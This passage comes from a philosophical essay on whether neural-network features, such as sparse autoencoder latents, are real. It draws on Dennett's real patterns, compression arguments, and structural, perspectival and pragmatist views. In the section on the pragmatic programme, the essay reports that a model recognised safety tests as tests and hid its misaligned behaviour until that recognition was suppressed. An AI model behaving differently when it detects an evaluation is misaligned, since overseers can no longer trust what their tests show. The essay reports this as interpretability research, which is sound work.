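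Peng and colleagues also cite work by Lindsey and colleagues, who used a related method to find which concepts a language model represents when it adds numbers or has just written the first line of a poem. This work is harder for instrumentalists to explain, because the researchers are trying to discover something about the model. A realist will ask what they have discovered if the model has no features. Instrumentalists can answer that researchers use a latent to form a hypothesis about how the model will behave, then test it by other means. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, the 2026 version of the argument by Peng, Movva and colleagues, leaves open whether SAEs are worse for known concepts and relies on their value for discovery.

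### The pragmatic programme

In late 2025 the Google DeepMind team announced a broader change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It had stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer networks. It now recommends that researchers try the simplest methods first and measure progress on "proxy tasks", which are concrete problems in today's models that resemble those they expect in future ones. The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, partly on lowering reconstruction error for a given sparsity. It came to regret using that error as its measure of progress, because nobody could tell from it what an SAE could do.

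Its main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests because it had become good at recognising them as tests. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction for this recognition. When they subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this simple direction, and the researchers had only a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model. Instrumentalists would count this as a success by their own standard. A realist could reply that the method worked because the model really does have a direction for recognising tests.

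Unlike philosophical pragmatism, the programme is a research strategy, and it doesn't commit the team to instrumentalism. The team says it can't rule out that more ambitious work would succeed with time. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that this way of choosing projects steers researchers away from deep truths, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted what their theories would be good for. This is also a reasonable worry about instrumentalism, because if networks have true units, researchers who only want tools may never find them.

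### Why would a mere tool work on new inputs?

Dictionaries also describe activations from text they were not trained on. A realist will say that this needs explaining, and that the obvious explanation is that the latents correspond to something in the network.

Van Fraassen answered the same challenge about science by comparing theories to animals. We don't need a special explanation of why mice run from their enemies, because mice that didn't run have died out. Scientists likewise abandon theories that fail, and the theories that survive are the ones that "latched on to actual regularities in nature" (van Fraassen, quoted in *On the Darwinian explanation of the success of science*, 2006). *But Can the Anti-Realist Explain the Success of Science?* (Wray, 2018) defends this reply. The reply applies well to SAEs, because training adjusts the directions until they fit the activations, and researchers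 can discard the dictionaries that turn out badly.

Selection explains why the surviving dictionaries fit the data researchers used to select them, but not why they continue to work. The philosopher James Robert Brown had a related doubt about van Fraassen's argument. He accepted that selection explains how well surviving theories organise known phenomena, but thought it left part of their success unexplained.

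Instrumentalists can explain this with ordinary statistics. A dictionary of latents works on new text because the new text resembles the old, just as clothing sizes fit next year's customers because the population hasn't changed. If that is the whole explanation, latents should become less reliable as inputs become less like the old ones. This happened to the "living room" latent in French and to the SAE probes on new jailbreaks.

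The ordinary probe for harmful intent is harder to explain this way. It worked almost perfectly on the new jailbreaks, which the team had chosen to make transfer difficult. Some regularity must connect the new prompts to the old ones and be present in the model's activations whether or not anyone trains a probe. A modest realist may be satisfied with that. The instrumentalist can accept the regularity without treating individual latents as parts of the network, just as one can accept that people's heights and arm lengths are correlated without thinking that anyone is a "medium" by nature.

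### Keeping the word

Eliminativists expect researchers to stop talking about features once they have a better account of networks. In the dispute about brains, Drayson describes a camp that explains intelligent behaviour by neural oscillators or dynamical systems, without representations. If a similar account of artificial networks succeeded, researchers might no longer need the word "feature". Instrumentalists don't predict this, because features could remain useful even then, just as engineers still use centres of gravity although they know that cranes are made of atoms.

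DeepMind's team moved away from one tool but kept the vocabulary, so its decision gives eliminativism little support. Smith and colleagues still call interpreting the concepts in a model's activations a crucial problem, and their main example of success depends on a direction. Eliminativism would gain more support if researchers found a way to explain and predict what happens inside models without directions or latents. Prompting already controls a model's output better than SAE-based steering does on a benchmark called AxBench, but a prompt doesn't describe anything inside the model.

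## Real patterns: compression as a test of reality

Dennett's position lies somewhere between realism and instrumentalism. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) asks whether beliefs exist, and begins with two critics' responses to his earlier comparison of beliefs to centres of gravity. One critic thought centres of gravity were obviously useful fictions, and the other thought they were obviously real. Dennett replies that the more interesting question is what makes some abstract objects better than others. He defines his "lost sock center" as the centre of the smallest sphere that would fit around all the socks he has ever lost. It is as precise as a centre of gravity, but it has no scientific use. He explains the difference in terms of patterns, which he measures in bits.

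### Bars, noise and bits

Dennett's main example is a picture, which he calls a frame, made of 900 dots in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, starting with black, which produces five black bars, a pattern he calls "bar code". He printed six frames using the same program but with different amounts of random noise. In frame D the bars are almost perfect, and in frame F nobody can see them.

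One way to send someone a frame is to list the colour of every dot. This list, the bit map, takes 900 bits and works for any frame. A shorter description of frame D gives the bars and then lists the dots that don't fit. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is more efficient than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". He took the idea from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who called a series random if nothing shorter than the full list reproduces it.

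Dennett doesn't count the bits for a noisy frame, but doing so shows how the rule works. Suppose that describing the bars takes 40 bits and giving the position of each wrong dot takes 10, enough to distinguish 1,024 positions. A frame with nine wrong dots then takes 40 + 90 = 130 bits. Frame A has 25% noise. If that means 225 wrong dots, their positions alone take 2,250 bits, making the description much longer than the bit map, even though the bars are easy to see.

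A better code solves this. The sender goes through the frame in order and marks each dot "right" or "wrong". Three marks in four will be "right", so the marks are partly predictable, and information theory gives the lowest average cost of each one:

0.25 × log₂(1/0.25) + 0.75 × log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 0.81 bits

The 900 marks take about 730 bits. With the 40 bits for the bars, the total is 770, which is 14% less than the bit map, so the bars in frame A are real. If half the dots were wrong, as in frame F, each mark would take a full bit and the total would be 940, which is more than the bit map. Dennett accepts that the bars in frame F are therefore not real. He knows his program drew bars there, but he thinks a pattern that nothing could detect is close to a contradiction.

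The sender could try to cheat by giving each frame a name and sending only the name. Dennett explains in a footnote that this would gain nothing. The code has to work for all 2⁹⁰⁰ possible frames, so the longest names would need 900 bits.

His next example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule about their neighbours. The rule determines every future state exactly. People who study the game still talk about "gliders", five-cell shapes that travel diagonally across the grid, although no cell ever moves. Predictions about gliders sometimes fail, because stray cells can break one, but they take far less work than applying the rule to every cell. Similarly, a neural network's weights determine its output exactly, so researchers don't need features for accuracy. On Dennett's view, features would be real if describing the network in terms of them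 took much less work and was still fairly accurate.

### Two patterns in the same data

Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern, expects many errors, and chooses his odds accordingly. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he is wrong only 5% of the time, but he has to work much harder for each prediction. Brown thinks his pattern is more real, and Jones answers that he is making just as much money with his own.

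In Dennett's second case, a realist can no longer reply that Brown simply knows more than Jones. Both predict the behaviour of a woman, Ella, from the beliefs and desires they attribute to her. They mostly agree, but Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. Suppose they make 100 yes-or-no predictions. Both are right on 85 and both are wrong on 5. They disagree on the other 10, and each is right on 5 of those, so each is right 90 times in total. If nothing predicts who will be right when they disagree, neither can use the other's successes to improve.

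If Ella does kill herself, Jones can treat it as noise, just as Brown did when he wrongly predicted whether she would order steak or lobster. Dennett concludes that there could be "two different, but equally real, patterns" in her behaviour, and that no deeper fact determines which one gives her real beliefs. Donald Davidson had compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. Dennett thinks this comparison makes the problem look too easy, because temperatures given in the two scales never conflict.

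If one dictionary merely rescales another's latents, the two are related like the two temperature scales. If they reconstruct activations equally well but find different concepts in the same sentence, they are more like Brown and Jones. Dennett could then call both dictionaries real, which an ambitious realist can't accept.

The comparison with Ella is weaker in one respect, because the inside of a network is much easier to examine than the inside of a person. Dennett admits that a detailed enough look at Ella's internal workings could have predicted her decision, but he replies that this would mean replacing talk of beliefs with a description that takes far more work. In a network, researchers can read every activation. When two dictionaries disagree about an input, researchers can also change the activation and see which dictionary better predicts the result. This may not settle every disagreement,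 but it makes it harder to assume that no evidence could.

### From beliefs to concepts in AI models

Dennett compares his view with those of several other philosophers. Goedecke, in *AI interpretability has the same problems as philosophy of mind*, a blog post, applies the same range of views to concepts in AI models:

| Philosopher | Beliefs | Concepts in AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Jerry Fodor | Physical things in the brain | Each has a direct counterpart in the weights |
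| Dennett, with Davidson | Patterns that are real enough to predict behaviour | They have no exact counterparts but are real enough, because they help to predict and control the model |
| Richard Rorty | A way of describing each other that we have agreed on | Whether they are real is the wrong question, because only usefulness matters |
| Paul Churchland | They don't exist, and neuroscience will replace them | They aren't real, and later research will show how models really think |

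Fodor's position corresponds to ambitious realism about features, Rorty's is closest to instrumentalism, and Churchland's is eliminativism. The entry for Dennett makes him sound more like an instrumentalist than he was, because under his rule a pattern can be real even if nobody ever finds it, let alone uses it.

Fodor thought that the patterns in people's behaviour must come from a cleaner version in the brain, partly hidden by noise. Dennett made his first six frames that way, by adding noise to perfect bars. He then made others almost in reverse. He scattered dots around five centres, so that the bars had soft edges, then sharpened the picture by repeatedly giving all the dots in a small window the majority colour. The result looks much like bar code, though he did not start with perfect bars. Dennett and Churchland both suspect that beliefs are similar, and that they get their sharp edges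 from being put into words.

Labels on latents may have the same effect, since a label can sound like a definite concept but predict its latent's activity poorly.

Dennett replies to Rorty that astrology also gives people an elaborate system of patterns, but nobody has got rich by betting on them, "only by selling the patterns to others". He answers Churchland that neuroscience will explain some of what folk psychology treats as noise, but that a description close to the bit map of the brain would be too cumbersome to replace talk of beliefs. A neural network's weights are already such a bit map, so an eliminativist about features needs a third kind of description that does better than features and is still much shorter than the weights. Goedecke thinks interpretability is too young for anyone to know what its dominant theory will be.

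### How many bits does an activation take?

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat a sparse autoencoder as a code for sending activations to a friend. The sender runs the encoder and transmits which latents are active and how strongly. The friend uses the decoder to rebuild the activation. If L₀ latents are active out of a dictionary of D, and each value takes B bits, the cost for each token is at most about:

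L₀ × (B + log₂ D)

The log₂ D term is the number of bits needed to pick one latent out of the dictionary. For GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, Ayonrinde and colleagues use a public dictionary with 25,000 latents, of which 65 are active for a typical token. Picking out a latent takes 14.6 bits and giving its value takes 7, so describing 65 latents takes 65 × 21.6, or about 1,405 bits. The raw activation has 768 numbers at 7 bits each, or 5,376 bits, so the dictionary's description is about a quarter as long.

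This comparison leaves out the errors. The reconstruction accounts for 93% of the variance in the activations, and Ayonrinde and colleagues concede that comparing it with an exact copy is slightly unfair. Dennett was willing to ignore noise for many purposes, but his test of whether a pattern exists requires counting the exceptions.

The leftover error is also a list of 768 numbers. It has 7% of the original variance, so its numbers are typically about √0.07, or 0.26, times as large. At a fixed precision, halving the size of a number saves one bit, so each of these numbers takes about 1.9 fewer bits than the original, and all 768 together take about 1,473 fewer. Sending the latents takes 1,405 bits, so the net saving is roughly 68 bits, or just over 1%.

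A better code would save another 300 bits by not encoding the order in which the sender lists the active latents, which doesn't matter. The total saving would then be about 7%, half what the bars save in frame A. So the dictionary probably does pass Dennett's test, but most of its apparent advantage comes from ignoring the error. Some of that error may also matter to the model, as the weaker results of probes trained on reconstructions suggest.

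The friend also needs the dictionary. Its 25,000 directions have 768 numbers each, which at 7 bits per number comes to 134 million bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues treat this as a fixed number of bits that becomes negligible with enough data, which is reasonable here. The dictionary saves more bits than it takes to send after about 34,000 tokens if we don't count the bits for the errors, and after about 360,000 if we count them and use the better code. Researchers use far more text than that just to label latents.

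The number of bits needed to describe the dictionary matters much more in an extreme case that Ayonrinde and colleagues consider, where every possible input has its own direction and only one latent is active at a time. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so for texts of 128 tokens the dictionary needs 50,257¹²⁸ directions. They give the description length as 13,993 bits per token, well above that of the raw activation, but they seem to have multiplied the two terms in the brackets instead of adding them. Specifying one direction takes 1,999 bits and its value takes 7, so the formula gives 2,006. That is less than half the description length of the raw activation, and there is no error to correct with further bits.

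This absurd dictionary therefore looks excellent only if we ignore the bits needed to send the dictionary itself. It has about 10⁶⁰² directions, and no amount of data would save enough bits to make up for sending them. Including only the inputs that actually occur doesn't help either, because each new activation then needs its own 5,376-bit direction as well as the bits that point to it, which is the same problem as with naming every frame.

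### Choosing between dictionaries

Ayonrinde and colleagues also use description length to choose the size of a dictionary. They trained sparse autoencoders on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and compared dictionaries with the same reconstruction error. Small dictionaries learned fragments of digits, many of which had to be active at once, while large ones learned near-copies of whole digits. Dictionaries of intermediate size gave the shortest descriptions, and their latents looked like pen strokes that several digits share. Realists can cite this result as support, because people write digits in strokes.

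Description length and sparsity can also rank dictionaries differently. Suppose two concepts, A and B, each occur in 10% of inputs. One dictionary has a latent for each. Another has three latents, for A alone, B alone and both together. The second has fewer active latents on average whether or not A and B are correlated, so a sparsity penalty favours it. But if A and B occur independently, the two-latent dictionary needs 0.94 bits per input and the three-latent one needs 0.95. If 90% of the inputs with A also have B, the two-latent dictionary still needs 0.94 bits but the three-latent one needs only 0.60, so adding a combined latent shortens the description.

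This may help with Smith's coloured shapes, where nine directions, one for each combination, could replace three for colours and three for shapes. If all nine combinations are equally common, an ideal code needs log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, to specify an object with either dictionary. The dictionary of six directions then gives the shorter total description because the dictionary itself is smaller. But the formula above encodes each active latent as a separate choice from the whole dictionary. With fixed strengths, it uses 5.2 bits for a colour and a shape but only 3.2 for a coloured shape, so with enough objects the dictionary of nine gives the shorter total description.

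The answer therefore depends on the code. Suñé and Martínez, in *Real patterns and indispensability*, give the usual reply, which is that the length of the shortest program for some data differs between programming languages by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the data. This makes compression objective in theory, but there is no general method for finding the shortest program, so researchers have to choose a code, and when the dictionaries are similar that choice can decide the result.

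Suñé and Martínez also point out that the best division of a dataset into pattern and noise doesn't identify individual patterns. A dictionary might compress activations well even if some of its latents contribute nothing. They call a pattern dispensable if a simpler one carries all its information about the data. They define a pattern as real if it carries information about at least one dataset and isn't dispensable there. This improves on an earlier definition by the philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross, under which a real pattern would remain real even after someone attached a lot of random noise to it. The data have to come from the world, because otherwise a random string would count as real if someone wrote it down twice and called the result a dataset.

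### Counting the work of interpretation

The philosopher Tyler Millhouse defends real patterns against the idea that scientific models are just useful fictions in the University of Arizona's *Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (2026). In two 2021 papers, he argued that Dennett's test needs changing. In the first, *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns*, he accepts that data are compressible only if they contain a pattern. But Dennett also treats simple high-level models as compressed versions of a system's detailed behaviour, and Millhouse argues that the way data scientists work undermines this step.

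Compressing a network's behaviour may not be enough to show that its features are real, because the short rule for modular addition fits a lookup table as well as the network that uses circles. A realist can respond by compressing the activations as well as the outputs, as dictionaries do, but it is then unclear how much the researcher adds when reading concepts into the compressed data.

Millhouse's second paper, *Really Real Patterns*, proposes that the more complicated an interpretation has to be, the less real the pattern is likely to be. A summary from the Santa Fe Institute illustrates the danger of spurious patterns with an experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found a signal that correlated with social perspective-taking.

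Goedecke describes a similar problem with probes. If researchers used a model the size of GPT-4 to probe a tiny language model, the probe could probably find a pattern for beliefs about other people's beliefs, even if the tiny model had no such concept. The probe could work out the concept from the text the tiny model was processing. Likewise, an observer could use their own knowledge of German to pick out a pattern for verbs in the brain of someone reading German words without understanding them.

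Millhouse's proposal explains why a linear probe, which has only one weight per neuron, is better evidence than a very large probe. Researchers already limit the power of their probes for this reason, and Goedecke adds that they should strengthen or weaken a pattern and see what the model does. Millhouse doesn't say how complicated an interpretation can be before the pattern stops being real. He may not need a sharp limit, because he is measuring how real a pattern is, but a safety researcher who wants to know whether a model has a given concept might need one.

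### Is every pattern real?

McAllister (2026) argues in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* that no such test can work. Any dataset is the sum of any pattern you choose and a remainder. Scientists often find several patterns in one dataset. The sea surface, for example, is about 20 kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles because the Earth rotates. It is also about 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka because the Earth's mass is unevenly distributed. Tides, currents and other local causes make it slightly higher at the Pacific end of the Panama Canal than at the Atlantic end.

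McAllister asks what could distinguish these patterns from bogus ones without relying on our preferences or on what we already believe about the world. He argues that successful prediction can't, because a pattern that fits new data less well is still present in that data, with more noise, and any limit on noise would be arbitrary.

He also rejects compression as a test of reality. Suppose some cause produces a pattern that gives the shortest description of a dataset. Changing the other causes at work could make a bogus pattern give the shortest description instead, even though the original cause is still producing its own pattern. He concludes that we have to treat all patterns as real, since something in the world must have caused every component of the data.

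Dennett's test can deal with the endless ways of dividing up data. If we treat a random frame as the "pattern" in frame A, describing it takes 900 bits, and since about half its dots will be wrong, correcting them takes another 900. This division is possible, but it makes the description twice as long as the bit map. McAllister's case of the changed causes is harder. Dennett would probably say that the original pattern is no longer present in the new data, as he does for frame F. Suñé and Martínez can say that it is still real, because a pattern has to be indispensable in only one genuine dataset. They would also have to accept the supposedly bogus pattern if it were indispensable in the new data, but that seems reasonable, since some combination of causes must have produced it.

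McAllister's own conclusion has a problem too. The causes of a measurement explain its total, but not every way of dividing that total corresponds to a cause. A tide gauge reading of 3 metres can be written as 50 metres minus 47, but it doesn't follow that anything raised the water by 50 metres.

Andersen, in *Pattern Ontologies At Work*, replies differently, treating compression as a sign that some pattern is present rather than as the definition of a pattern. Andersen defines a pattern by the conditions for recognising it and the amount of error allowed. This definition includes silly patterns, such as every third car that passes a junction. Andersen thinks that is harmless, because the definition was never meant to settle which patterns scientists should use. That choice is a question of method and depends partly on how a pattern connects with others. Wallace (2024), in *Real Patterns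 in Physics and Beyond*, also thinks that real patterns are only part of the answer to what exists at different scales in physics.

If Andersen or McAllister is right, any direction would qualify as a real pattern, so we learn very little by calling one that. The curve detectors would still differ from a random direction in having a place in a circuit.

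## Middle positions: structure, perspective and purpose

If every direction counts as a real pattern, a realist about features needs a more selective view. Philosophers of science have developed several such views between realism and instrumentalism. Structural realists believe in the relations a theory describes, but not necessarily in its objects. Perspectival realists think a claim can be true from the standpoint of a particular method. Pragmatists judge an idea by what people can do with it.

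### Structure that survives a change of theory

John Worrall brought structural realism into current philosophy of science in 1989 to reconcile the no-miracles argument with the argument that we should expect our theories to describe objects that don't exist, since many successful past theories did. In the nineteenth century Augustin Fresnel made good predictions about light by treating it as vibrations in an elastic solid, the ether. James Clerk Maxwell's theory later replaced the ether with the electromagnetic field. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007) quotes Worrall's view that the continuity between the two theories was "one of form or structure, not of content". He concluded that we should believe in the mathematical structure of our theories.

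Even phlogiston fits this picture. Chemists who believed in it already classed burning, breathing and the calcination of metals as one kind of process, and the smelting of ore as the reverse. Lavoisier's oxygen theory kept that classification and dropped phlogiston.

Interpretability researchers have also changed the objects they study, from neurons to directions to latents. For a structural realist, the real things in a network would be subspaces, the distances between activations, and the ways a change in one layer causes changes in later ones. A subspace is everything you can reach by scaling and adding a few chosen directions. For example, you can reach every point on a floor by walking some distance north or south and some distance east or west. Northeast and northwest would describe the same floor equally well, so you can believe that a subspace is real without believing that the directions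 used to describe it are real parts of the network.

Worrall claimed that we can know the structure of unobservable things but not their nature. James Ladyman argued in 1998 for an "ontic" version, on which structure is what fundamentally exists. The ontic version seems more natural for networks. Researchers can read every weight and activation, so it is hard to see what hidden nature a feature would have.

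### Newman's objection

In 1928 the mathematician M. H. A. Newman raised a problem for Bertrand Russell's structuralism. If we say that some relation with a given structure holds among a set of things, but not which relation, we have said almost nothing about them except how many there are.

Suppose someone claims that, among the activations for "king", "queen", "man" and "woman", some relation links king to queen and man to woman, and links no other pair. This is true of any four distinct activations, even in an untrained network, because we can define the relation as a list of those two pairs. We could just as easily define one that links "king" to "woman" and "man" to "queen". The finding about word embeddings was informative because it was about a specific relation, in which the vector from "king" to "queen" is nearly the same as the vector from "man" to "woman".

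This is a serious problem because, as Stemeroff (2022) points out, structural realism would collapse into instrumentalism if a theory's structure had no "grip on reality". *Newman’s Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman’s Objection!* (Lutz 2017) finds the objection damaging on only one reading of Russell. On another reading, we know how the relations are structured but not which objects stand in them, which is substantial knowledge and is what structural realists claim to have.

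Most replies limit which relations count. Melia and Saatsi suggested adding phrases such as "it is physically necessary that", which an arbitrary list of pairs wouldn't satisfy. Yudell (2010) argues in *Melia and Saatsi on structural realism* that this works only if they also restrict the range of relations in advance, a solution they had rejected. Smithson (2017) writes in *Newman's Objection and the No Miracles Argument* that critics often complain that such replies "give up the spirit" of structural realism.

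That complaint matters less for networks, where researchers can name a relation and test whether it has effects. They can add the difference between the vectors for "woman" and "man" to an activation and see whether the model then treats a king as a queen. Some theories of mental representation have a similar requirement. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) assumes a theory on which a match between internal and external structure can make something a representation, ideally with an "exploitation criterion", which requires the system to use the match.

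### Ladyman and Wallace on real patterns

Ladyman, in *Patterns All The Way Up*, turns Dennett's idea into a general criterion of existence, "to be is to be a real pattern". A pattern is real if we need it for projectible generalisations, which extend to new cases and let us work out what would happen if conditions were different. Boyle's law, by which halving a gas's volume at a fixed temperature doubles its pressure, qualifies even though it fails if the volume changes quickly. Andersen's pattern of every third car at a junction doesn't qualify, because we can't infer anything else about a car from its being third. So we don't have to follow McAllister in treating all patterns as real.

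Ladyman also expects a real object to show up in more than one kind of measurement. Some of the last people to doubt that atoms exist were persuaded when Jean Perrin showed that several independent ways of counting them gave matching answers. The Game of Life is a misleading example here, because a glider can be observed only on the grid. Similarly, a latent that researchers have found only in recorded activations has shown up in only one kind of measurement. The Arabic-script latent meets this standard better, because removing it also affects the model's predictions.

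Wallace begins with a sealed box of fluid. One theory describes about 10²⁴ atoms, and another describes a continuous substance with a density and temperature at each point. Physicists can derive much of the second theory from the first. An instrumentalist may say that only the atoms exist, but atoms depend on deeper physics, which itself approximates something unknown. A consistent instrumentalist would therefore have to deny the existence of nearly everything science has described. This argument is weaker against instrumentalists about features, who can say that only the activations exist, since they know exactly what those are.

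Wallace thinks the mathematics comes first, and that ontology, the account of what exists, is a way of putting the mathematics into words. We could treat density as basic and add it up to get mass, or treat mass as basic and define density as mass per volume in ever smaller regions. The equations are the same, and Wallace thinks we can use whichever description suits the task. If two sets of directions describe the same subspace, asking which set contains the true features may be like asking whether density or mass is basic. He hesitates to extend his view beyond physics, because other sciences depend more on ordinary language. His view fits directions better than concepts, because a network's computations are pure mathematics and labels such as "Arabic script" are not.

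It is unclear how many machine-learning researchers think this way. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (Culcu, 2025) classified three of five papers as treating structure as a human construct and none as structural realist. But one person did all the classifying, and none of the five papers was about mechanistic interpretability.

### Different perspectives on one network

Ronald Giere modelled his *Scientific Perspectivism* (2006) on colour vision. Most people have three types of colour receptor, but some have only two and can't distinguish certain reds from greens. Two apples may differ in colour from one perspective and not from the other, though both kinds of viewer are responding to the same light. Giere thought scientific instruments and theories were perspectives in this sense. Michela Massimi, who defends a related view in *Perspectival Realism* (2022), stresses that scientists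 working from one perspective can assess claims made from another.

On this view, "this layer has a latent for Arabic script" could be true relative to a large dictionary but not relative to a small one that has only a latent for non-Latin scripts. The number of features would then depend on the dictionary as well as the layer.

Claims about features can still be wrong, because researchers can choose a dictionary but not the results they get with it. The label "mentions of living rooms" was wrong about French text even for someone who accepted that dictionary. Researchers with different dictionaries also study the same activations and outputs. Turning off a latent amounts to subtracting a vector, and the network's response doesn't depend on what anyone calls that vector. If two researchers predict different responses to the same subtraction, at least one of them is wrong.

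A modest realist may object that these shared facts don't depend on perspective, and that they are all a realist needs. Perspectival realists can agree about the facts, but add that every description of a layer in terms of features involves choices. This claim still conflicts with ambitious realism.

### Features as things to work with

In *Pragmatism* (1907), William James describes campers arguing about a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree is always between it and him. They disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. James says the answer depends on what "round" means in practice, and that agreeing on a meaning ends the argument. The man goes round the squirrel if the word means passing to its north, east, south and west, but not if it means getting behind it at some point.

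The question of whether a direction is "the honesty feature" may be similar. Calling it that could mean that the direction predicts honest answers or that adding it to activations produces them, and one could be true without the other.

John Dewey treated ideas as tools for solving the problems that prompt inquiry. Hasok Chang proposed in *Realism for Realistic People* (2022) that something is real to the extent that people can rely on it in activities that fit together and achieve their aims. On Chang's account, a direction that helped researchers detect a concept, steer the model and predict its mistakes would be more real than one that only helped with detection. Van Fraassen would stay agnostic about whether even the more useful direction is real, whereas Chang treats its successful use as what makes it real.

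Google DeepMind's pragmatic programme also judges methods by their results on tasks. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) object in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that success on a test task supports a wider conclusion only if that success depends on something that also holds outside the test. They worry that pragmatism can become an excuse for vagueness.

### Invariances and interventions

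Joshi and colleagues propose that researchers ask which properties of a representation stay the same across all the descriptions that fit the evidence, and which interventions the representation supports. These questions would replace the question of whether it recovers the one true set of coordinates.

Their argument starts from the fact that mixing an autoencoder's latents together in any reversible way doesn't change the reconstruction error if the decoder undoes the mixing. One solution might have separate latents for speech and music, while an equally accurate solution has latents that blend the two. A sparsity penalty rules out many of these solutions but doesn't guarantee that only one is left. The evidence determines only an "equivalence class", the set of descriptions that researchers can't tell apart using the observations and interventions they have.

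New kinds of interaction can make this set smaller. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. Likewise, if sentiment and topic always change together in a collection of texts, no method can separate them, so researchers need texts in which one changes without the other. Joshi and colleagues call the available interactions "affordances", a term from the psychologist James Gibson, and think their approach is close to structural realism. A more ambitious realist will point out that one filing was magnetised before anyone brought a magnet, so a difference can exist even when we can't detect it.

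The proposal also implies that some tasks require identifying the latents less precisely than others. A linear classifier works equally well after any reversible linear mixing of the latents. Steering may need only the right subspace for a concept, while editing a single piece of knowledge requires the individual latents.

Joshi and colleagues also sort claims using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal evidence. Taking refusals as an example, the lowest level is a correlation between certain activations and the model's refusals. At the second level, researchers change the activations and find that the refusal rate changes on the prompts they tested. The highest level is a counterfactual about one case, for example that a particular change would have made the model refuse a prompt that had jailbroken it. Evidence at one level doesn't establish a claim at a higher one.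 In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, about half used wording that could suggest a higher level than the evidence reached. The study relied on how people usually understand verbs such as "encodes", so it doesn't show that half the claims were mistaken.

### Do features have meanings on their own?

The same choice between units and relations comes up for concepts. Holists about meaning think a word's meaning depends partly on its relations to other words. Language models seem to fit this view, since they place words with similar meanings close together. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, asks whether dictionaries of features undermine holism. If "king" is just "masculine" plus "royal" plus "leader", its meaning could come from those parts, and its distance from "queen" would be a by-product.

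Grindrod replies that latents aren't parts of a meaning just because an activation can be rebuilt from them. You could print every English word on its own sheet of paper, cut each sheet into ten columns, and rebuild many words from columns they share. You could learn about the printing from the columns, but not about what the words mean.

Grindrod also looks at how Bricken and colleagues' main dictionary handles "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*. Only four latents contribute noticeably. They respond to forms of "grow", to words ending in "-ing", to words that predict "me" or "myself", and to verbs about the body. The first already covers most of the word's meaning, so it is hard to see the others as ingredients of that meaning. In a dictionary for a Gemma model, he found latents for salt and for air conditioning systems, which are no more basic than ordinary words. He concludes that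 features belong alongside words in a network of similarities.

Grindrod compares two models' meanings by checking whether a word has the same nearest neighbours in both. This works only if features are separate items that we can count. There is always another direction between any two, so if every direction counted as a feature, nothing would have a nearest neighbour. Grindrod answers that we wouldn't expect a meaningful feature halfway between salt and air conditioning. That is plausible, but it rests on intuition.

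### Two dictionaries for one clock

Suppose a layer stores the hour as a point on a circle, as in the earlier clock example, with 12 at (1, 0) and 3 at (0, 1). The layer may have hundreds of neurons, but the hours all lie in one two-dimensional subspace, and later layers read the hour from the angle. Dictionary P has four latents, pointing at 12, 3, 6 and 9, and dictionary Q has four pointing at 1, 4, 7 and 10. Both dictionaries span the same subspace, but they have no direction in common.

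| Hour | Activation | Latents active in P | Latents active in Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.87, 0.5) | "12" at 0.87, "3" at 0.5 | "1" at 1 |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | "12" at 0.5, "3" at 0.87 | "1" at 0.87, "4" at 0.5 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | "3" at 1 | "1" at 0.5, "4" at 0.87 |

Both dictionaries rebuild all twelve hours exactly. Each uses one latent for four of the hours and two for the other eight, and the latents' values add up to the same total in both. If the hours are equally common, we can't use reconstruction error or sparsity to decide which dictionary is better.

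A structural realist would say that the circle is real and that none of the eight latents is a basic part of the network. Newman could object that we can arrange any twelve activations in a circle if we choose the relation freely. But here the relation is the angle between activations, and turning any activation by 30 degrees makes the model behave as though it were an hour later. Whether separately trained dictionaries of real models share subspaces in this way is an empirical question.

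A perspectival realist would accept "there is a latent for 3 o'clock" as true from the standpoint of P and false from that of Q. The two dictionaries must still give consistent descriptions of the network. If someone using P turns off "3" when the hour is 2, the activation becomes (0.5, 0), a weak version of 12. Someone using Q can subtract the same vector and should predict the same output. Because each dictionary is so easy to translate into the other, this case is closer to Wallace's mass and density than to Dennett's disagreement about Ella.

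A pragmatist would ask what the dictionaries are for. With either dictionary, a researcher can make the model act as if it were three hours later by passing each latent's value to the next latent round the circle. Making the model lose track of 3 o'clock without affecting other hours is harder. Turning off "3" in P also damages 2 and 4, and turning off "4" in Q turns 3 into a weak 1. A dictionary with twelve latents, only one active at a time, could allow this edit, so a pragmatist who needed to edit single hours would choose it.

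## Do features depend on the choice of coordinates?

In the clock example, two dictionaries that differed by a 30-degree rotation described the hours equally well. Researchers can go further with transformers, the networks behind most current language models, by rotating the coordinates of the network itself and adjusting its weights to keep the outputs the same. Realists therefore have to say which of their claims about features still hold after such a rotation.

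### Rotating the residual stream

For each token, a transformer carries a list of numbers, called the residual stream, from layer to layer. Each layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix of weights, computes something, and adds the result back through another matrix. At the end, an output matrix converts the stream into a score for every possible next token.

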